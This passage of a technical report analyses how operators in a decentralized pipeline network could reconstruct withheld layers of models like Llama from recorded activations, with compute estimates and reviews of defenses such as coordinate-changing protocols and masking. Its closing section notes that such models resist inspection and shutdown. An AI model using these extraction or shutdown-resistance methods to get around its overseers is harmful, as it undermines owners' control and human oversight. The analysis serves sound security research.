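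The experiment used a record of moves rather than activations, but it shows that data from the trained model can reduce the compute needed to replace the missing part. Martic and colleagues warn that an attacker might have access to previous activations or be able to inject training data, but they tested neither. Their own scheme would supply the activations, since in their example one party holds the first layer and sends its output to the other party at every training step.

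### The weights and recordings for one Llama layer

Simple arithmetic can roughly estimate the samples and compute needed to rebuild one layer of Llama 3.1 8B from random weights. None of the layer-wise training studies covered earlier measures this for a full-size language-model layer.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions. The model has 32 layers, activations with 4,096 entries, and a feed-forward part that expands them to 14,336. Each layer has 32 query heads but only 8 key and value heads, and a configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) puts the length of each head at 128. Keys and values therefore have 8 × 128 = 1,024 entries. The feed-forward part has three matrices, as a listing in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) shows. The weights in one layer are:

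- query and output matrices: 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 = 33.6 million
- key and value matrices: 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 = 8.4 million
- feed-forward matrices: 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 = 176.2 million

With 8,192 normalisation weights, the total is 218.1 million, or 2.7 per cent of the model's 8.03 billion.

At 16 bits per entry, one activation vector takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes. A billion tokens therefore take 8.2 terabytes at each boundary, or 16.4 terabytes for both. An operator could store that on several hard drives, or train on the activations as they arrive and then delete them. The 65,536 tokens that Yun and colleagues used for their linear map need only about a gigabyte for both boundaries.

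The time needed to collect activation pairs may be a greater obstacle than the space needed to store them. Suppose a network processes 1,000 tokens per second, counting prompts and replies. An operator with the only copies of the stages on both sides of the gap would record 65,536 pairs in about a minute and a billion in 12 days. If the operator ran one of ten copies on each side, it would see only a hundredth of the pairs, and collecting the same samples would take about two hours and three years, respectively.

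### The compute for each replacement

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's guide to its database of models, gives standard rules for counting operations. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as many, because the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass. This gives the usual formula:

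training operations = 6 × weights × tokens

Fitting the linear map takes little compute. Forming X_inᵀX_in takes 2 × 65,536 × 4,096² operations, or 2.2 × 10¹², and forming X_inᵀΔ takes the same number. Solving the equations adds about 0.2 × 10¹², for a total of 4.6 × 10¹². A processor that does only a trillion operations per second at 64-bit precision would finish in five seconds.

The main unknown for a full-size layer is how many tokens it needs. A billion is a reasonable assumption, because Bercovich and colleagues trained their replacement parts on that many and saw diminishing returns after half a billion. However, those parts mostly started from the original weights. Training on a billion tokens in one pass takes 6 × 218 million × 1 billion = 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. This formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which add at most 8 per cent for sequences of 2,048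 tokens.

Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Training the 8B model from scratch therefore took about 6 × 8.03 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in one layer | 218 million | Arithmetic from published dimensions |
| Storage per token at each boundary | 8,192 bytes | Arithmetic, at 16 bits per entry |
| Linear fit on 65,536 tokens | 4.6 × 10¹² operations | Arithmetic from a published sample size |
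| Tokens for a full-size layer | 1 billion | Assumption |
| Storage for those tokens at each boundary | 8.2 terabytes | Arithmetic from that assumption |
| Training a full-size layer | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations | Arithmetic from that assumption |
| Training the whole model from scratch | 7.2 × 10²³ operations | Arithmetic from a reported number of tokens |

On these figures, training the layer takes about 1/550,000 of the compute needed to train the whole model, because the layer has 37 times fewer weights and trains on 15,000 times fewer tokens.

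During the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, each H100 graphics card performed about 400 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one card would train the layer in 55 minutes and the whole model in 57 years. A small operator would probably be slower. The LLM-Streamline experiment described earlier trained a similar layer for about five hours on one card, at roughly 40 trillion operations per second. At that rate, training the layer would take about nine hours, which is a more realistic estimate. Reading the recordings could take longer than the calculations, because a single hard drive that reads 200 megabytes per second would need 23 hours to read 16.4 terabytes.

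### How the budget depends on the token count

The compute estimate is low mainly because of the assumed number of tokens. If the layer needed all 15 trillion tokens that the original model trained on, local regression would take 2.7 per cent of the compute needed to train from scratch. That is still below the tenth that Long and colleagues consider out of reach for individual attackers and coalitions, though a tenth would not cost much for a model this small.

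Local regression also uses less compute per token. In the units of the earlier BLOOM example, replacing the 17th of the 32 layers takes 49 units per token by training inside the frozen model and 3 by local regression. But training inside the frozen model on a billion tokens would still take only 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/34,000 of the compute needed to train from scratch. Boundary activations matter most if they also reduce the number of tokens needed. Comparing the two methods on the same missing layer would show how much they reduce it.

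If Martic and colleagues' figure of 40 per cent of the original training compute applied to Llama, completing the model without activations would take 2.9 × 10²³ operations, over 200,000 times the budget for layer-wise regression. This comparison favours regression, because the 40 per cent was measured for full recovery, and nobody knows how much performance a layer trained on a billion tokens would recover. The figure also comes from image classifiers and may not apply to language models. The closest language-model figure is Long and colleagues' estimate of about 60 per cent, for a model whose layers were all present but no longer fitted together.

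Measured running times support the claim that local training takes less compute. Oh and colleagues compared OverRep, which trains a few layers on stored activations, with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices by running the whole model. LoRA used 6.1 times as much GPU time as OverRep on Qwen3-14B and 34 times as much on Qwen3-30B-A3B. These figures include the time to record the activations, and OverRep made twice as many passes through the data as LoRA.

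*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) is less encouraging for an attacker. In its experiments, a provider converts a model's components into a form that is hard to adapt to new tasks, and the attacker trains ordinary components to imitate them. The attacker first fits each one to the recorded outputs of the component it replaces, then trains the rebuilt model to match the original's final predictions. For Qwen3-0.6B, even the recovery that used the least compute took a non-negligible fraction of the compute needed to pre-train a similar model. That attacker has to rebuild components throughout a small model, while the Llama compute budget covers one layer of a larger one. Still, the result suggests that regression on activations doesn't always take little compute.

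### The operator's own stages

The budget leaves out the compute the operator uses to run stages and get the recordings. Long and colleagues measure an attack by its "excludability ratio", the compute needed to produce an equivalent model divided by the compute needed to train the original. They count the compute an attacker uses to take part in the network as well as any later training.

Suppose each stage is a single Llama layer. Running the two neighbouring layers forward for a billion tokens takes 2 × 2 × 218 million × 1 billion operations, or 0.9 × 10¹⁸. This brings the total to 2.2 × 10¹⁸, for a ratio of about 0.000003. With ten copies of each stage, the operator has to process ten tokens on each side for every pair it records, and the compute needed to take part rises to 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. The network might pay the operator for this work.

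### What makes a sample informative

The number of tokens is a useful measure only if the tokens differ. For a linear map, a new sample helps if it points in a direction that earlier samples barely covered. A transformer layer needs more variety, because the samples must also activate different feed-forward units and make the attention heads attend to different earlier tokens.

Because tokens from the same passage resemble each other, each one adds less than an independent token would. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. If a sample contains n items in groups of m, and any two items in a group have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average the sample is worth only

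n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. Take 65,536 tokens and a correlation of just 0.01. In passages of 2,048 tokens they are worth about 3,100 independent ones, and in passages of 128 tokens about 29,000. Fitting a layer is not the same as estimating an average, and the correlation is invented, but many short passages clearly give more variety than a few long ones. The drawback of short passages is that they can't teach a replacement to attend to distant tokens, so the operator needs some of both.

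Reconstructing rare skills requires a large sample. If a feature matters for one token in a million, a billion tokens contain about a thousand examples of it, while a sample of 65,536 tokens has a 94 per cent chance of containing none. A replacement built from a sample with no examples would behave arbitrarily when the feature appeared, and a test on similar traffic would probably not reveal the fault.

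Live traffic may also cover the wrong subjects. Llama 3's training data was roughly 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent maths and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. If only 1 per cent of a network's traffic were code, a billion recorded tokens would contain 10 million tokens of code, compared with 170 million in a sample that followed the training mixture. An operator that can submit requests could fill such gaps with its own text. It would not need the original training data, but similar data would help. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* compared three collections of web text and found that recovery was more efficient with text close to the collection the provider had used, which an attacker generally doesn't have.

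### Rounding and compression

Recording activations at 16 bits loses nothing if the machines already compute and send them at that precision, which is the standard setting for Llama 3.1 8B. Compressing them to 8 bits halves the storage but adds noise. For example, if the largest entry is 100, a simple scheme might divide the range from −100 to 100 into 256 evenly spaced levels. The levels would be about 0.8 apart, so many ordinary entries could round to the same value. Practical schemes usually scale small groups of entries separately, so a large entry reduces precision only within its own group.

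Noise in X_out tends to average out over many samples, but noise in X_in biases the fit no matter how many samples the operator collects. Suppose a block adds 0.5x to an input x with variance 1, and the recordings of x contain independent noise with variance 0.25. Least squares then gives a coefficient of 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4 instead of 0.5. The operator can avoid this bias by recording the input after compression, because that is the vector the missing layer received.

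### Joint training after the layer is fitted

A replacement that fits well by itself may still need training with the rest of the model, which can take more compute than the regression. Bercovich and colleagues tested small amounts of this joint training on Nemotron-49B, a compressed version of a 70-billion-weight Llama model. It kept 97.8 per cent of the original's combined score on a knowledge test and a conversation test after 0.72 billion tokens, and 99.6 per cent after 8.68 billion.

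Training all of Llama 3.1 8B on the same numbers of tokens would take 3.5 × 10¹⁹ and 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 27 and 320 times the compute budget for the layer. The larger figure is only 0.06 per cent of the compute needed to train the model from scratch. Nemotron-49B had kept much of the original model, so an operator filling a larger gap might need more joint training.

The budget also covers only one successful run. An operator would probably have to try several learning rates and starting points, and ten attempts would take ten times as much compute.

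### Why counting weights does not give the sample size

Each pair supplies 4,096 output numbers, so about 53,250 tokens provide as many equations as one Llama layer has weights. An operator could still fail to reconstruct the layer with far more tokens, or succeed with far fewer.

Having more equations than weights doesn't guarantee success, because some samples carry no information about some weights. One-token sequences, for example, can't be used to determine the query and key matrices. Even with varied sequences, training may settle on a poor solution, as it did when part of AlexNet was retrained with the rest frozen, even though the entire training set was available.

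53,250 is not a minimum either, because a useful replacement doesn't have to reproduce every weight. Yun and colleagues' sample supplied 268 million output numbers for seven missing layers with 1.5 billion weights, which is less than a fifth of an equation per weight. The fitted matrix still recovered more than two-thirds of the lost accuracy. Good starting weights, such as those of a public model that the owner had fine-tuned, could reduce the number of samples further.

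An owner can measure how many samples a reconstruction needs, since it has the layer and can generate unlimited input-output pairs. It could train replacements from random weights on 10 million, 100 million and a billion tokens, then test each inside the full model on text from new documents. If performance were still rising steeply at a billion tokens, limiting the traffic that any operator sees would provide real protection. If performance had levelled off near the original's by 10 million, an operator who saw both sides of the layer in the 1,000-token-per-second network could record enough data in under three hours.

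## Protecting withheld layers against reconstruction

An owner can make reconstruction harder in three ways. It can assign stages so that no operator sees both boundaries of a withheld block, which prevents any one operator from collecting paired samples. It can keep changing the coordinates of the activations, so that recordings and weights from different times don't fit together. Or it can mask the activations, so that operators compute with numbers they can't interpret.

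### Keeping one operator off both sides

Careful stage assignment can prevent an operator from collecting matching inputs and outputs of the withheld layers, provided that neighbouring machines send activations directly to each other instead of through the client, as in Petals.

Long and colleagues assign machines to stages at random and don't tell them which stage they hold. They also suggest a stricter rule that limits each participant to a single stage. This rule works only if the owner of each machine can be identified. Otherwise, one owner can evade it with a Sybil attack, registering under several names and proving only that each has a machine able to run a stage. Two separate owners can achieve the same result by pooling their recordings.

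The risk grows with the square of the hidden owner's share of the machines. Suppose a network has ten parallel pipelines of 32 stages, and the hidden owner controls 1 per cent of the machines. The chance that it holds both neighbours of any given stage is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Each pipeline has 30 stages with a neighbour on both sides, so across all ten pipelines an average of 0.03 stages are exposed at any moment. If the owner controls 10 per cent of the machines, the average is three.

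Frequent reassignment would give even an owner with few machines many chances to hold the stages on both sides of another stage. The owner could also collect the weights directly. By Long and colleagues' formula, an owner with 0.1 per cent of the machines in this network has an 80 per cent chance of having held every stage after 500 random reassignments. They therefore propose that each machine keep the first stage it is assigned.

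The drawback is that an owner already on both sides of a stage can record activations for as long as it likes. If the network handles 1,000 tokens per second, each pipeline carries 100 per second. In 11 minutes, the owner would have enough activation pairs to fit Yun and colleagues' linear map, and in about four months it would have a billion.

### Changing the coordinates at each boundary

Unextractable Protocol Models, which Long and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, are designed to stop someone from collecting the stages one at a time. The network regularly changes the weights on both sides of each boundary while keeping the model's output the same.

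Let V be the last weight matrix of one stage and U the first of the next. If Z is the input to V, the first stage sends X = ZV and the next stage computes XU. Now take a random invertible matrix T. Multiplying by T and then by its inverse changes nothing, so

(ZV)U = (ZVT)(T⁻¹U)

The first stage replaces V with VT, the next replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T. The model still computes the same function, but the vectors that cross the boundary are XT instead of X.

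For example, suppose X is (2, 1) and U is a single column with entries 3 and 1, so the next stage computes 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Let T be a rotation that turns (2, 1) into (−1, 2). The new column has entries −1 and 3, and the result is (−1) × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 7 again. But if someone combines the new first stage with an old copy of the next one, they get (−1) × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1 instead of 7.

Residual connections carry X past the stage's weights, so each one needs a square matrix to convert the incoming coordinates into the outgoing ones. This matrix depends on the coordinate changes at both boundaries, so a copied stage works only with neighbouring stages from the same time. RMSNorm also needs an extra matrix because some choices of T change a vector's length. In total, each transformer layer stores four additional d × d matrices.

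Long and colleagues mainly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, so rounding errors grow slowly as the changes accumulate. With matrices that stretch some directions more than others, the bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of changes.

### The bridge matrix

Each change multiplies the activations at a boundary by another matrix, so after six changes the original activations X have become XT₁T₂T₃T₄T₅T₆. Suppose a participant copied the stage before the boundary when three changes had been made, and the stage after the boundary when all six had. To join the two copies, the participant needs the bridge matrix T₄T₅T₆, which converts the older copy's output into the form the newer copy takes as input.

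The participant knows T₆, because both neighbours receive each new matrix, but it was absent for T₄ and T₅. If only one change separates the two copies, the participant knows the whole bridge matrix. Long and colleagues therefore make new machines wait for two intervals between changes before they join.

A participant who wants the complete weights now has to obtain every stage within three consecutive intervals. In a network with 32 stages and ten copies of each, a participant with 0.1 per cent of the machines has about a 10⁻⁴⁹ chance of doing so in any three consecutive intervals. With 5 per cent of the machines, the chance is about 1 in 2,300, so if each interval lasts 30 seconds, the participant is more likely than not to succeed within a day. These figures assume that the network reassigns machines at random in every interval. Keeping machines in place and making new ones wait would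 greatly slow the participant down, but the example shows that the protection depends on no hidden group controlling more than a small share of the network.

Matching activations would reveal the bridge matrix. If the same text passes through the model at both times, the older activations X_old and the newer ones X_new satisfy

X_new = X_old × (bridge matrix)

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and d independent vectors are enough to solve it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack would take almost no compute compared with training. They consider it impractical because a network that serves many users is very unlikely to send the same text through the same boundary twice. That assumption deserves testing in a chat service, where many conversations may open with the same instructions.

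A participant could also try to force the activations to match. Long and colleagues propose detecting this by comparing the distribution of each machine's outputs with those of its earlier outputs and of other copies of the stage.

### What the changes cost

Long and colleagues measured the overhead of making one change every 30 seconds on Llama 3.2 1B. The changes added about 3 per cent to response time, 0.1 per cent to network traffic and 10 per cent to graphics memory. After 10,000 changes, which would take about three and a half days at that rate, perplexity had risen by less than 0.01 at 32-bit precision.

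At 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the model became unusable. To prevent this, each machine can keep a more precise copy of its weights on disk, apply every change to that copy, and run the model with a rounded version of it.

The method also works during training, with some restrictions. Long and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 billion tokens and changed the coordinates every half-million tokens. With orthogonal matrices, the final loss was within 0.01 of the loss from training without changing coordinates, and training took 1.6 per cent longer. They used the Muon optimiser because the widely used Adam stores squared gradients, which have lost their signs and so can't be converted to new coordinates.

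All these experiments simulated the network on a single machine. The overheads in a real network would depend on its connections and the number of requests it processes together.

### The excludability ratio and the fine-tuning test

Long and colleagues judge their method by the excludability ratio, which is the compute needed to produce an equivalent copy divided by the compute used to train the original. The ratio is close to 0 if someone steals a complete, working set of weights, and 1 if training from scratch is the attack that needs the least compute.

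To estimate the ratio for their method, they imagined an attacker who had collected every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, each at a different time. They treated each transformer layer as a stage and put mismatched coordinates at every boundary. The assembled model had a perplexity above 60,000, about the same as a model with random weights. They then fine-tuned it on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and compared the number of tokens this took with the number needed to train the same architecture from scratch.

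The fine-tuned model needed at least 60 per cent as many tokens as training from scratch to reach a perplexity of 20. To reach 17, it needed about 80 per cent as many with orthogonal changes, and about the same number with changes that also stretched the vectors. The results were similar for Meta's released weights and for weights that the researchers had trained on FineWeb.

Meta's original model has a perplexity of about 19 on this text, so a copy at 20 would fall outside the half-point tolerance that Long and colleagues suggest. Closing the gap would take more than 60 per cent of the training.

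Both figures are far above the tenth that they consider out of reach for individual attackers, and above the roughly 40 per cent that Martic and colleagues measured when they retrained image classifiers with a missing part. But both figures fall short of Long's 2024 standard that extraction should cost more than training from scratch.

The test shows only how much compute is needed for the attack the researchers tried, which was fine-tuning on text without any recorded activations. They also report results only for models with many mismatched boundaries. With just a few mismatches, the best learning rate was closer to the one used for ordinary fine-tuning, so an attacker who had obtained most stages at the same time might need much less compute. Freezing the collected weights and training only a stitching layer at each boundary might also take less compute, but Long and colleagues give no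 figures for that.

### Pairs from within one interval

Long and colleagues' fine-tuning test also doesn't include a replacement fitted by layer-wise regression to paired samples from a single interval, when the coordinates don't change. They don't measure the resources needed to train a missing stage inside the frozen model either.

An operator on both sides of a withheld stage can record X_in A and X_out B during one interval, where A and B are the accumulated coordinate changes at the two boundaries. It can fit a replacement directly to these pairs, and the replacement will work with the neighbouring stages' weights from the same interval. If W is the best linear map in the original coordinates, A⁻¹WB is the best in the new coordinates and predicts equally well.

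The changes do remove one shortcut, fitting only what the stage adds to X_in. In the new coordinates, the residual connection multiplies the vectors by an unknown matrix, A⁻¹B, so the operator needs at least d pairs that cover all directions, or it will lose part of the residual stream.

The number of pairs it can collect in one interval is

interval in seconds × tokens per second × share of traffic that passes through both of the operator's machines

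The table gives the number of pairs for a 30-second interval. The higher traffic level is calculated from the 0.1 per cent overhead. In Llama 3.2 1B, where d = 2,048, a new matrix contains half as many numbers as the activations for one batch of 4,096 tokens. About 500 batches, or two million tokens, must therefore cross the boundary in 30 seconds for the matrices to add only 0.1 per cent to the traffic.

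| Traffic | Operator runs the only copy on each side | Operator runs one of ten copies on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens per second | 30,000 pairs | 300 pairs |
| 68,000 tokens per second | 2 million pairs | 20,000 pairs |

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 30,000 pairs are probably enough to fit a linear map, since Yun and colleagues' smallest sample was about that size. A sample of 300 pairs would be far below the minimum of 4,096.

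Shortening the interval from 30 seconds to three would cut the number of pairs per interval from 30,000 to 3,000, but 30,000 is already too few. The network would also have to change its coordinates ten times as often, and if the delay grew in proportion, responses would take about 30 per cent longer. At the original setting, even an operator with the only copies would need about 33,000 intervals to collect a billion pairs for training a full-size nonlinear replacement.

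However, the interval doesn't limit how many pairs an operator can collect if it keeps the stages on both sides of the withheld stage. At each boundary, the sending stage generates the new matrix and passes it to the receiving stage, so this operator sees every new matrix at both boundaries. The protocol tells participants to delete the matrices, but a dishonest operator could keep them and convert all its recordings to the same coordinates. Only stage assignment limits the number of pairs such an operator can collect.

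The operator could then replace the one stage it surrounds, but it would still need all the other stages in matching coordinates to get a complete model. Changing the coordinates makes those stages hard to collect, so the method offers some protection even if one stage is easy to reconstruct.

### Splitting the weights and masking the activations

An operator can still learn from the relationships between activations after a change of coordinates. In the secure-inference attack described earlier, even using a new random order for each vector's entries did not protect the weights. Masks hide more by adding random numbers that only a trusted machine can remove.

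Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, designed a system for companies that want to run most of a model on cheap but insecure machines. It splits selected weight matrices into a sum:

W = W_trusted + W_exposed

The trusted machine keeps W_trusted, the parts of the matrix with the largest singular values, which most affect the matrix's output. The untrusted machine gets the rest. If the trusted machine keeps 50 singular values from a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, its share of the multiplication takes about 2.4 per cent as many operations as the whole.

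Without masks, the untrusted machine could eventually solve for W, as in the exact recovery of a linear layer. The trusted machine therefore processes each input vector a as follows:

1. In advance, it picks a random vector r and computes W_exposed r.
2. It sends a + r to the untrusted machine.
3. The untrusted machine returns W_exposed(a + r).
4. The trusted machine subtracts W_exposed r, adds W_trusted a and applies the nonlinear function.

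All the masked arithmetic uses whole numbers and wraps around at a large prime, like the hours on a clock. In a small example with single numbers, the prime is 1,009, a = 5, r = 700, W_exposed = 3 and W_trusted = 20. The untrusted machine receives a + r = 705 and computes 3 × 705 = 2,115, which wraps around to 97. The trusted machine has already computed 3 × 700 = 2,100, which wraps around to 82. It subtracts 82 from 97 to get 15, the correct value of 3 × 5, then adds 20 × 5 = 100 for a total of 115. Because r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,008, the 705 gives no information about a.

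The masks protect only what the two machines exchange. The untrusted machine also has W_exposed, and an attacker might be able to repair it by training. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) proves that a version of the protocol with every layer split leaks nothing beyond the model's inputs and outputs. But this guarantee protects the model only if the split is "safe", meaning that W_exposed barely helps someone who can already query the model. Nobody has proved that splits of real language models are safe.

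The evidence for safety comes from a small experiment. Refael and colleagues removed the trusted parts from Phi-2, a small language model, and fine-tuned the rest on a public instruction dataset, using small additional matrices. Fine-tuning failed to repair the model in splits that left 92 to 97.5 per cent of it exposed. The experiment didn't use recorded activations, and a more thorough attack might do better. Removing fewer than ten singular components from one matrix could raise perplexity from about 10 to thousands, but this doesn't show that the missing components are hard to relearn. Fifty components of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix have only about 400,000 free parameters.

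The original SLIP design also leaves some paired samples readable because it splits only some layers, to save time. Whenever the next layer isn't split, the trusted machine sends that layer's input to the untrusted machine without a mask. The untrusted machine computes the input to the first layer in a split stretch and receives the output of the last, so it can record input-output pairs for the whole stretch. It also knows most of each weight matrix in that stretch. Splitting every layer, as Jain and colleagues do, prevents this exposure of pairs.

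But splitting more layers slows the model down. For a simplified Llama 2 with 70 of its 224 weight matrices split, Refael and colleagues estimated a total delay of 222 milliseconds, including 71 for sending data. Their formula counts the 35-millisecond network delay only once, although each split matrix needs a message in both directions. Counting it for all 140 messages would add almost five seconds. The trusted machine also has to prepare the masks, which they say takes a lot of computation. The system is more practical if both machines are in the same building.

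Jain and colleagues add a way to catch an untrusted machine that returns false answers. The trusted machine multiplies W_exposed by a few secret random vectors in advance. It can then check each answer with a few short calculations, with a negligible chance of accepting a false one.

Neither version prevents someone from training a copy on the model's ordinary answers. Refael and colleagues know of no rigorous defence against this, and describe limiting queries and adding noise to responses as ad hoc. The effectiveness of a query limit also depends on how well the network can detect one person using several accounts.

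Some masking systems protect users' text but not the weights. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) hides a user's activations from an untrusted graphics card by mixing the vectors of different tokens with a fresh secret matrix for each batch. The weights on the card are public, but if they were secret, this mixing wouldn't hide them from someone who saw the card's inputs and outputs. The card receives a mixed matrix U and returns UW, where W is the weight matrix, so someone with enough of these pairs can solve for W without undoing the mixing.

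### Does a lack of equations protect the weights?

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, use a counting argument to protect weights in a system called Talaria. A cloud company holds the weight matrices, and the client's text stays inside a confidential virtual machine, which hardware isolates from the rest of the cloud. The virtual machine masks its activations and sends them to the cloud's graphics cards, which multiply them by a weight matrix W. The virtual machine then removes the effect of the mask from the result.

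To remove the mask, the virtual machine needs the mask's product with W. During setup, it sends the cloud a matrix M with m rows and gets back MW. It builds every later mask as a combination of M's rows. M and MW don't determine W, because each column of W has d unknowns but only m equations, and m is smaller than d.

With d = 2 and m = 1, suppose M is the row (1, 2) and the result for one column of W is 7. If the column's entries are w₁ and w₂, then

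w₁ + 2w₂ = 7

The entries could be 1 and 3, or 3 and 2, or infinitely many other pairs. More computing power can't narrow this down, because the information isn't there.

The argument fails under repeated observations. A second row, (1, 1), with a result of 4 gives w₁ + w₂ = 4, so the only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and forbid the cloud from answering for a second, independent M. They also acknowledge that normal use produces the missing equations. For every token, the virtual machine handles both the true input E and the true output EW. A client who could read d independent examples could solve for W. With d = 4,096, a service that processes 1,000 tokens per second would produce 4,096 vectors in about four seconds.

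The weights are therefore safe only as long as the client can't look inside its own virtual machine. Talaria restricts the machine to approved software and lets the cloud verify that nobody has changed it. Huang and colleagues don't consider attacks that infer secrets from timing or other physical traces.

An attacker may learn something useful even with fewer than d observations. In the example, every possible column gives the right answer for (1, 2) and any multiple of it. An attacker who recorded real activations would know what W does in the directions those recordings cover. Since activations in language models cluster around a few directions, that could be enough to build a working replacement. Reconstructing the layers behind a pipeline boundary is harder than recovering a single matrix, but limiting an operator to fewer than d samples would not guarantee protection there either.

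The small value of m also weakens the protection of the client's text. All the masks are combinations of the m rows of M, which the cloud has seen, so the cloud can look at the activations in the remaining d − m directions, where the masks have no effect. The same paper warns that masks confined to known directions would leak information this way.

### Harder to inspect and harder to stop

Protecting the weights from participants also keeps them from people who have good reasons to examine them. Long and colleagues concede that Unextractable Protocol Models prevent anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights. Researchers could not examine the activations for signs of unwanted behaviour, for example, and people could host harmful services without fear of a takedown. Long and colleagues propose that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules on its use and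 publish measurements that outsiders can check. This monitoring covers the behaviour that participants observe, but doesn't replace access to the weights.

Long sees one safety benefit in making weights impossible to extract. When a company releases or loses a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them to remove safeguards. If no one can extract the weights, changes to the model have to go through the network's decision process, in which many participants have a say.

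The same arrangement makes the model hard to switch off. It keeps running as long as enough machines remain to hold all its stages, so stopping it requires nearly everyone to leave within a short time. Participants who earn money from the model would have to give up that income, and newcomers would have to decline to replace them. Long considers this the most serious long-term risk of the approach.

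Outsiders may have a last resort for stopping a dangerous model during training. If the network checks contributions only occasionally and fines participants for bad ones, outsiders could pay to join and submit enough bad updates to ruin the model. Better verification would protect honest participants from sabotage but also remove this option. Long suggests that the only way left to stop the model might then be physical, such as cutting the communication links between its machines.
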